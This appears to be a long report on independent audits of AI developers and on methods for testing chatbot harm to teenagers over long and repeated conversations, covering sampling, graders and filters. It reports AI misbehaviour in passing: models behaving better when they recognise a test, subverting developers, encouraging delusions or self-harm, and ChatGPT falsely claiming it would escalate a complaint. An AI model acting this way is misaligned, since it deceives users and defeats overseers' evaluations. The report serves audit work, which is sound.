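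According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also learned when each model became available to most employees, which outsiders can't see if the model is never released.

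Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access in October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company could decline individual requests, though it gave METR more than METR had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's scores for them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or three times as fast. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

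The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

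*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Such impressions are a poor guide to the overall speed-up, because an engineer can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for the training run.

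### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted content. METR wrote, in a passage that Brinsa quotes, that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know where the gaps are, which is much better than a report that only looks complete, but they still can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

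Redaction was less of a problem in METR's earlier work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies withheld nothing from readers that was important to METR's conclusions. The difference probably comes from the subject, since evidence of how a company speeds up its research is valuable to its competitors. This suggests that, in a chatbot audit, crisis logs may be easier to publish than experiments that made teenagers stay longer.

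### How METR's view differed from the August risk report

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.

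METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The measurement is too uncertain for a gap of 0.03 to matter, so the public wording was misleading in implying that the speed-up was clearly below two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. Their practical disagreement was over the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed. METR's estimate of about twice the old rate was for October, so it doesn't by itself show that the August figure was wrong.

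Only someone with both versions could have made this comparison. An auditor under Adam's Law could similarly compare the operator's summary for the attorney general with the full audit report, if the contract allowed the auditor to comment on the summary.

### Why the companies want confidentiality

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It says independent evaluators can instead study the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The company said the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

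Redacting details that could accelerate AI research has some merit, because if faster research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would reduce safety. But the same redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then copy each other's safety practices, and scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

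A partial solution is to give the full text to someone other than the managers whose work it covers. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of management but still part of the organisation, so a regulator would be a better recipient.

### What these arrangements lack as audits

Embedded assessors often have no precise audit criteria. Cotra writes that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring that risk. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence than check the companies' claims one by one. That is sensible for a young science, but two competent teams could examine different things and reach conclusions that nobody can compare.

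The claims Apollo will test at OpenAI include "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion." This sets no standard for how strong the evaluations must be. Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its original level. Whether that crosses a limit of two depends on whether the limit applies to the whole speed-up or only AI's share. The invented operator's rule that a reviewer must read a flagged conversation within 24 hours is much easier to audit.

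The assessors also have no legal right to work inside the companies. Bank supervisors can rely on the law if a bank objects, but Gyges points out that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Illinois SB 315 will require audits of large developers from 2028, but the current arrangements depend on agreements and promises. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired, said publicly after the November announcement that Altman's promise had been an "awkward overpromise".

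Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. This is some evidence that METR does not simply favour the companies, although an evaluator that can lose its access still has a reason to hold back some criticism.

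That review also led to a kind of correction. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report, and published both its original review and an updated one so readers could see both opinions. But Anthropic had no duty to make the changes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A company can use that time for repairs, but without a corrective plan, the delay may only postpone disclosure. Transluce can take disputes about access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. That could get a blocked paragraph published without fixing the problem it describes.

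Finally, these assessments largely leave out harm to ordinary users. Apollo is looking for models that subvert their developers, METR has studied the pace of research, and Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's internal tests. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest to a parent's concerns, but a good test for manipulation doesn't measure how often a chatbot manipulates real teenagers. To measure that, an assessor would need the conversation logs, a clinician to help read them, and permission to publish the results.

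## Testing risks that build up over long and repeated conversations

Most tests of chatbots score one reply at a time. This works for some requirements in Adam's Law, such as the rule against claiming to be human, but it is a poor way to find harms that develop over weeks.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells the invented operator's chatbot that nobody at school understands her, and it replies that this sounds lonely and that it's glad she told it. Most reviewers would pass that reply. But if she gets much the same reply every night for four months, and the chatbot never suggests talking to a friend or an aunt, she may come to depend on it, although no single message is at fault. Delusions can also build up gradually. A chatbot may call a strange idea interesting and, days later, help the user act on it. Crisis responses can start well and get worse, so a tester who sends one message about suicide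 from a new account may see only the chatbot's best response.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* that risk was highest when a chatbot's normally supportive behaviour reinforced the user's particular problem. For example, reassurance comforts most people, but it can help an anxious person keep avoiding what they fear.

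Averages over a whole conversation can also hide changes in a model's behavior from turn to turn. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that two versions of ChatGPT referred simulated users to outside help about equally often overall. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. ChatGPT-5's pattern is much safer for a user who is getting worse.

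### A small risk over 200 sessions

Suppose each session has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a harmful exchange, and what happens in one session doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting through 200 sessions safely is then 0.999^200, or about 0.82, so about 18 per cent of users would have at least one harmful exchange. The invented operator's 100,000 teenagers have ten sessions a month, so they would reach 200 in 20 months, and about 18,000 of them would have had a harmful exchange by then. An auditor who tested 500 separate sessions would still have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no harmful exchange.

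Sessions are not independent when a product has memory, because each session can start from where earlier ones ended. If the risk of a harmful exchange rose steadily from 0.1 per cent in the first session to 0.5 per cent in the 200th, about 45 per cent of users would have at least one over the 200 sessions. An auditor who tested only new accounts would measure a risk of 0.1 per cent per session and predict that only about 18 per cent of users would.

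The harm could also fall on a few people. Suppose 1,000 users face a 10 per cent risk in every session and the other 99,000 face none. The average across all sessions is still 0.1 per cent, but now only 1 per cent of users come to harm, about 20 times each. A failure rate per session can't distinguish this from the case where 18 per cent come to harm, mostly once. To fix the problem, the operator would need to find those 1,000 users rather than slightly reduce the failure rate for everyone.

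Even without memory, sessions wouldn't be fully independent, because the same troubled teenager returns each time. Memory can also help, since a chatbot that remembers a user's suicidal thoughts from March may take more care with a question about painkillers in June.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that memory can become "silently authoritative", so that a system treats a passing remark as established knowledge. If a girl jokes that her parents hate her, the chatbot might store this and treat it as true for months. The paper recommends testing for out-of-date memories and for bad influences that persist between sessions. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for long-term memory, checks whether stored information leaks into unrelated subjects or makes the chatbot agree with the user when it shouldn't.

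### Studies of long conversations

Weilnhammer and colleagues used an AI model to simulate 30 kinds of user. Each combined one of five psychological vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and insecure attachment, with one of six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns (one user message and one reply each). Another AI model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

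Risk scores rose as conversations went on, fastest with simulated users prone to mania or psychosis. Scores were significantly lower for simulated users with no vulnerability. Newer models generally did better than older ones, although xAI's Grok was an exception. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in some conversations with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies also improved, and the effect was still detectable five turns later.

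The worsening over time is hard to interpret, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke a safety failure. They may have pushed harder in the eighth turn than in the second.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by replaying real messages. They took conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbot use, cut the conversations into stretches of up to 20 messages, and had each model write a reply at each point. With 350 earlier messages added, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 per cent of cases where the user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 per cent. Only the longer conversations had that many earlier messages, so the two rates may come from somewhat different sets of conversations.

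Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, because a model might do worse with a longer history just by copying the bad replies already in it. A further 100 messages still raised the rate of delusion-linked replies by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four. The effect on flattery was too small to distinguish from zero.

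Bigger and newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm at 63.2 per cent of the points where it should have, compared with 25.0 per cent for the original chatbots, but the small model Qwen3.5-9B did so at only 5.0 per cent. Replaying conversations can't show whether a model would have calmed the user down early, because its replies never reach the user and it has to continue from another chatbot's words.

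Two other studies have designs worth borrowing. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulates teenagers whose reactions vary when the chatbot offers help or refuses a request, so a teenager may accept a limit in one run and push back in another. This shows whether a chatbot keeps refusing when the teenager argues, though only for chatbots that refuse in the first place. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tests chatbots with the same distressed users, with and without a delusional belief, which separates the effect of the delusion from that of the distress.

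| Study | Users | Length | What it compares | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 30 simulated profiles | Up to 10 turns | Vulnerabilities, wishes and chatbots | AI model, checked against 27 clinicians |
| Moore and colleagues | Real histories from 18 people | Up to 20 messages, with earlier ones added in some tests | Short and long histories | AI model, checked against human labels |
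| Kirgis and colleagues | One simulated user in 14 scenarios | 20 turns | The developer interface and ChatGPT itself | Two people, and an AI model |
| *SAFE-Teen* | Simulated teenagers in scenarios clinicians wrote and reviewed | Up to 20 turns | Reactions to help and to limits | Criteria that clinicians helped refine |
| *Lost in Delusion* | 30 simulated personas | 16 turns | Distress with and without a delusion | AI model, with people checking a subset |

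Weilnhammer, Moore, Kirgis and their colleagues all tested models without memory across sessions, so their work provides good evidence about long conversations but little about repeated ones. A test that follows simulated users through months of sessions would help fill that gap. Companies have since released newer models, so the test designs are more useful to an auditor than the scores.

### What OpenAI has changed since August 2025

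OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly suggesting a suicide hotline at first, but giving an answer that went against its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI promised to strengthen these safeguards and to research how to keep them working across separate conversations.

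OpenAI later announced that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The compliance rate for responses to emotional dependence rose from 50 to 97 per cent.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. The company reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50 per cent within long conversations and by 39 per cent across separate ones. For harm to others, the reported gains were 16 and 52 per cent respectively.

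OpenAI gave no starting rates, but the gains limit how high they could have been. A rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so if it improved by half, it was at most 67 per cent before. The model had therefore been failing at least a third of these difficult suicide and self-harm cases. This is consistent with the 95 per cent figure if the new cases were harder, but it shows that a reliability figure means little unless readers know how the model was tested. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, and an auditor should read a sample of them.

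Moore and colleagues independently tested GPT-5.4 and found that longer conversation histories were still associated with more delusion-linked replies and less discouragement of violence. They used the developer interface, which lacks the memory and other additions of the full product, so their results can't show how well the safety summaries work.

Adam's Law allows an operator to use similar notes for children even when memory is off. The text on GovBuddy excludes information necessary for a child's safety from its definition of persistent memory, so an operator that turns memory off does not have to discard warning signs.

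### Running a test over many sessions

The auditor first chooses a harm and writes down what would count as an instance of it. If the harm is dependence, the test can measure only the chatbot's behavior, because a simulated user can't become dependent. One criterion might be that when the user mentions an invitation from a friend, the chatbot says something that makes her less likely to accept.

Clinicians then help write the user profiles. Each should include the user's age, problems and writing style, what she wants from the chatbot, and what happens to her over the months. A few profiles should describe teenagers with no serious problems. Without them, a chatbot could do well on the test by sending everyone who mentions a bad day to a crisis line.

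For the invented operator, each simulated user might have 40 sessions of 15 turns over four simulated months, once with memory on and once with it off. The operator's test environment needs to be able to move its clock forward, because if all 40 sessions carried the same date, the test would never reach the date when a safety note expires.

Users can sometimes continue an old conversation even with memory turned off. Adam's Law lets the operator store conversations for users aged 16 and 17 to continue later, as long as the operator doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. At one turn a minute, a teenager who spent the default limit of two hours a day in the same conversation would pass 350 messages on the second day. The auditor should therefore include some long conversations that a user keeps resuming.

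Auditors also need to vary the order of events. In one version, the user might write in session 5 about wanting to disappear and ask in session 30 how many painkillers are safe. In a second, she asks about painkillers first, and in a third she does both in the same session. The painkiller question is identical each time, and only access to the earlier remark gives the chatbot a reason to answer it carefully. If its answer is the same in every version, the chatbot isn't using that remark.

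Chatbots can reply differently to the same message, so each history needs several runs. With 12 profiles, three orders of events, memory on and off, and three runs of each combination, the auditor would have 216 histories containing 129,600 replies.

Graders should judge each history as a whole, as well as individual replies. They should note whether the harm occurred, in which session it first appeared, and whether the chatbot recovered. Suppose they find the harm in 27 of the 108 histories with memory on (25 per cent) and 11 of the 108 with it off (10 per cent). The difference is about 15 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25. The true uncertainty is greater, because the auditor learns less from nine histories of the same invented girl than from histories of nine different girls.

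Estimating how often real teenagers come to harm still requires real conversation logs. Auditors can run the same histories again, along with new ones the operator hasn't seen, to check whether a repair worked.

### How far people and AI graders agree

129,600 replies are too many for people to read, so an AI model has to do most of the grading while clinicians check a sample. The auditors should report how well the model's grades agree with the clinicians'.

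Weilnhammer and colleagues collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians. The correlation was 0.49 between a clinician's ratings and the AI grader's, and 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. Kirgis and colleagues similarly found that two research assistants agreed with the AI grader more than with each other. So an AI grader can agree with people as well as they agree with each other, but that's a low standard when people disagree this much.

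In earlier work on the method that Moore and colleagues used, the AI grader matched the majority human label 77.9 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, was 0.566, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The auditor should report agreement separately for each harm. Graders will seldom disagree about whether a reply contained a crisis-line number, so a figure that combined this question with one about excessive praise would hide disagreements about praise. If clinicians disagree with each other, the criterion may be too vague. The clinicians on *SAFE-Teen* refined their criteria through 11 rounds of scoring and discussion. If graders practice this way, the final agreement figure should come from conversations they haven't discussed.

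When harms are rare, most of the replies an AI grader flags can be harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and the grader catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 585 replies, of which 495 are harmless. Clinicians need to check the flagged replies before anyone counts them as failures, and also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful replies the grader missed.

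AI graders may also share the chatbot's blind spots. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude models both to play the users and to grade the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out safest, with an average score of 1.02 (lower is safer). When they repeated its test with GPT-5 in both roles, its score rose to 1.9. This was still better than the next-best chatbot's 3.02, and the researchers concluded that using models from the same family didn't explain the good result. But the score had nearly doubled, and they were comparing it with scores Claude had given the other chatbots. Retesting all nine chatbots with GPT-5 would have been more convincing.

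Scores from a Claude grader and a GPT grader had a correlation of 0.91. This is reassuring about the choice of grader, but models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes, such as rating a flattering reply as kind, which only the clinicians would catch.

### Unrealistic users and recognisable tests

In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then described riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital, apparently while still chatting with ChatGPT. ChatGPT responded positively. A real person would probably have stopped chatting, so it isn't clear what a good score for that part of the conversation would mean.

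Clinicians rated the conversations by Weilnhammer and colleagues 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1 per cent of exchanges clearly artificial, but the exchanges they rated were short. A simulated girl could sound real in every message and still behave unlike any real teenager over four months, because she never gets bored, changes the subject or goes away for a week.

Clinicians helped check whether the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* sounded realistic, without knowing which candidate simulator had written each conversation. An auditor with access to real logs can also compare real and simulated conversations by message length, gaps between sessions and how often users change the subject. If real teenagers write nine words per message and the simulated ones write 60, the profiles need more work.

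A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real users. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was being audited, but a chatbot could recognise a test without mentioning it. Anonymising real conversations can also introduce clues. Moore and colleagues replaced names with invented full names, some with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat.

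The auditor can edit some of the conversations to remove clues that they are tests, then see whether the scores change. If the operator can supply the model's hidden reasoning, the auditor can search it for references to a possible test.

The operator's staff might also recognise a test, for example if 50 new accounts appear on the same afternoon and all start discussing self-harm. Test accounts on the live product should therefore start on different days, and the operator shouldn't have a list of them until the test is over.

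### Testing the developer interface instead of the product

A dispute over election information shows what can happen when testers don't use the same product as the public. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported results from the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, which asked seven AI services common voter questions. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or out of date one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

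NPR covered the test in November 2026 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the web version.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published twelve days before the results, says the company's safeguards include directing people to accurate voting information, and a test that bypassed this would not fairly represent the consumer product. But if the web version gave similar answers, the objection doesn't explain the errors. Someone could settle the matter by asking both versions the same questions on the same day and publishing the answers together.

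Kirgis and colleagues compared how two ChatGPT models behaved in long conversations through the developer interface and in ChatGPT itself. They ran 14 scenarios on each model in both settings, for a total of 56 conversations. According to OpenAI's documentation, the developer versions existed specifically for evaluating the models in ChatGPT. But ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the developer interface as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the consumer version behaved worse. An auditor therefore can't treat the developer interface as a worst case, or correct its results by a fixed amount.

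Results can also change with the test date. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with those an earlier project got in August using the same developer interface and scenarios. Negative behaviour was about ten times as common as positive behaviour in August, but by October the ratio had reversed. An audit report should therefore give the date and product version for every run.

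Testing the consumer product by hand is slow. Research assistants copied each message between the simulated user and ChatGPT for 28 of the conversations, or 560 replies. At two minutes a reply, the invented operator's 129,600 replies would take 4,320 hours, so the auditor needs automated access to the complete product. To check the automated results, it could then repeat five complete histories by hand in the ordinary app, which would take about 100 hours. If the app behaves very differently, the auditor can't base its conclusions on the automated results until the operator has found out why.

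## Drawing conclusions from samples of real conversations

To find out how often a chatbot fails real teenagers, the auditor has to examine logged conversations instead of simulated ones. The hypothetical operator logs a million conversations a month, so the auditor has to sample them.

### Choosing what to count

The measured rate of harm depends on whether the auditor counts replies, conversations or users. Suppose 100 of the invented operator's million monthly conversations are harmful. Each of the 100 has 15 replies, one of them harmful, and comes from a different user.

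| Unit | Number harmed or harmful | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 100 | 15 million | 1 in 150,000 |
| Conversation | 100 | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| User, over a month | 100 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| User, over a year | Up to 1,200 | 100,000 | Up to 1 in 83 |

All of these rates describe the same product, and an operator that wanted to look safe would publish the first.

Published figures also differ depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, but only 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15 per cent of users and 0.03 per cent of messages. For suicide they were 0.15 and 0.05 per cent, but these aren't directly comparable because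 the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the 0.15 per cent of users who show signs of suicidal intent in a given week were the same people every week, the yearly figure would stay near 0.15 per cent, but if they were different people each week, it could reach 7.8 per cent.

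The unit an auditor counts should depend on the audit criterion. To check a rule against claiming to be human, the auditor can count replies. To check crisis referrals, the auditor should count conversations, because the chatbot might give the crisis line's number in its next message. Sessions are a poor unit where users resume old conversations, since one discussion about running away from home might span five sessions. To assess whether a user depends on the chatbot, the auditor needs that user's whole history.

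### How many conversations to read

If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of *n* conversations has a 1 − 0.9999^*n* chance of including at least one harmful conversation. This chance reaches 95 per cent at about 30,000 conversations. If clinicians spent ten minutes on each conversation and were paid $150 an hour, reading the sample would take 5,000 hours and cost $750,000.

Even then, the auditor would know little about the rate of harmful conversations. If it found none in 30,000, the true rate could plausibly be 1 in 10,000, or 100 a month. If it found one, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400.

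To estimate a rate, the auditor has to find several cases. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) suggests that an event with a probability near 1 in 100,000 may need about a million samples to produce about ten cases. For the invented operator, finding ten cases would require clinicians to review about 100,000 conversations at a cost of $2.5 million, and the interval for the estimated rate would still run from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400. Common failures are much cheaper to measure. A sample of 400 flagged conversations was enough to show that reviewers opened roughly 13 per cent of them late.

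Dividing the sample by version makes harmful conversations even easier to miss. If 30,000 conversations were spread evenly over a year's twelve versions of the chatbot, there would be 2,500 per version, and the auditor would have only a 22 per cent chance of seeing a harmful conversation from any particular version.

These calculations also assume that the conversations are independent, but conversations with the same user tend to resemble each other. Statisticians measure this with a within-user correlation, which is 0 if a user's conversations are no more alike than those of strangers and 1 if they are all the same in the respect measured. If the auditor takes ten conversations from each of 3,000 users and the correlation is 0.2, the standard correction, called the design effect, is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The sample of 30,000 then provides only as much information as 30,000 / 2.8, or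 about 10,700, independent conversations. The chance of finding a harmful one would drop from 95 per cent to roughly 66 per cent. To restore the 95 per cent chance, the auditor would need 84,000 conversations from 8,400 users.

It is easier to spread the sample across many users. If the auditor draws 30,000 conversations at random from the year's twelve million, it will seldom get more than one or two from the same user. Anthropic checked for this in a 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude and found no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any of the main categories. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how requests develop during a conversation, checked by repeating its estimates with one conversation per participant. This method gives light users as much weight as heavy ones.

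A sample spread thinly across many users is no use for detecting harms that build up over months. To find those, the auditor should choose users at random and read their whole histories. If 1 per cent of users are coming to harm, a random sample of 300 users has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. At 120 conversations per user a year, one year of their histories comes to 36,000 conversations, which would take longer to read than the scattered sample.

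### What an automated filter misses

It is expensive to have clinicians read tens of thousands of harmless conversations, so operators use automated filters to choose which ones people should see. Suppose a filter has 80 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80 per cent of harmful conversations, and 99 per cent specificity, meaning that it ignores 99 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, the filter will flag 80 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations will be harmful.

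Reading one month's flagged conversations would take about 1,700 hours, which is expensive but possible. The filter also missed 20 harmful conversations, and finding them among about 990,000 unflagged ones is the bigger problem. The auditor would have to read nearly 140,000 of those for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

In principle, the auditor could estimate the true rate from the number of flags without reading anything. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures how often its users see prohibited content. When labelling errors become large enough to matter, they use the Rogan–Gladen formula:

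true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the invented operator, the formula gives (1.0079% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), which is the correct rate of 0.01 per cent, or 100 conversations in a million. But the result is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the auditor put that rate at 0.99 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the formula would give 227 harmful conversations, and at 1.01 per cent it would give a negative number, so people have to read the flagged conversations when a harm is this rare.

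### Stratified samples, complaints and seeded cases

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the conversations into groups and samples each group separately. If it can read 30,000 conversations, it might choose 5,000 flagged and 25,000 unflagged ones. It would expect to find about 40 harmful conversations in the flagged sample, and could estimate that the whole flagged group contained between 63 and 98. It would probably find none in the unflagged sample, which would rule out more than about 120 in the unflagged group. The month's total would therefore be between about 60 and 220. A simple random sample of the same size would be expected to contain three harmful conversations, giving a range of about 20 to 290.

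The auditor has to weight each group by its true size. Otherwise, finding 40 harmful conversations in 30,000 would lead it to estimate a rate 13 times too high. The auditor could also make a separate group of the conversations that the filter scored just below its threshold, since many of the harmful conversations it missed are probably there.

Pinterest's system sets each item's chance of selection using a risk score and the number of views, then weights the results to correct for the bias. Dobi and colleagues report that, per item labelled, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. But favouring high-risk items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, the most extreme setting produced a confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate setting did, partly because a few low-scoring items received very large weights. *Label-Efficient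 Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines this method with sampling from separate groups, which offers some protection when the risk scores are unreliable.

Complaint-led sampling starts with conversations that users, parents or lawyers have complained about. It finds serious cases quickly but can't show how common they are, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. The findings also depend on who complains. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports, 95 from the users themselves and 90 from other people. Loss of insight, where a person can no longer recognise that a belief is false, appeared in 60 per cent of the second-hand reports but only 22 per cent of the first-hand ones. However, 21 per cent of the first-hand reports described a chatbot encouraging harm, compared with 1 per cent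 of the second-hand ones, perhaps because a parent can notice that a child has changed without seeing what the chatbot wrote.

Some complaints never reach the company. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of one man's conversations with ChatGPT, with his permission. When the man realised the chatbot had encouraged his delusions for nearly a month, he asked it to report the problem to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely said it would escalate the conversation for internal review. An auditor should therefore search the conversation log for users who tried to complain to the chatbot.

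Auditors can use seeded test cases to estimate how many harmful conversations the filter misses. For example, an auditor inserts 200 conversations that clinicians have already judged harmful and counts how many the filter flags. If it flags 160, its sensitivity is about 80 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 74 to 85. If readers then confirm that 80 of the real conversations it flagged are harmful, the auditor can estimate that there were about 100 harmful conversations among all the real ones.

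This method works only if the seeds resemble the real cases. If the clinicians wrote obvious examples and the filter catches only 40 per cent of real ones, the total would be 200. The best seeds probably come from old complaints that the filter's developers haven't seen. The auditor should also add a few seeds to the conversations its own readers review, since their attention may drift after a thousand routine ones.

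### What analyses of real conversations have found

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. With that many users, OpenAI's weekly percentages imply that at least 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and at least 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI used categories that outside mental health experts had reviewed, and warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. It gave no sample sizes or margins of error for the rates and didn't report the sensitivity of its detection system, so outsiders can't tell how large the errors might be. It also estimated that a model update had reduced undesirable responses in real use by 65 to 80 per cent. Clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of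 the time, which leaves some doubt about what counts as undesirable.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a chatbot will distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

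Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. An auditor of a general-purpose assistant could therefore sample personal conversations more heavily. A later analysis on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page found that only about 6 per cent of a random sample of one million conversations sought personal guidance.

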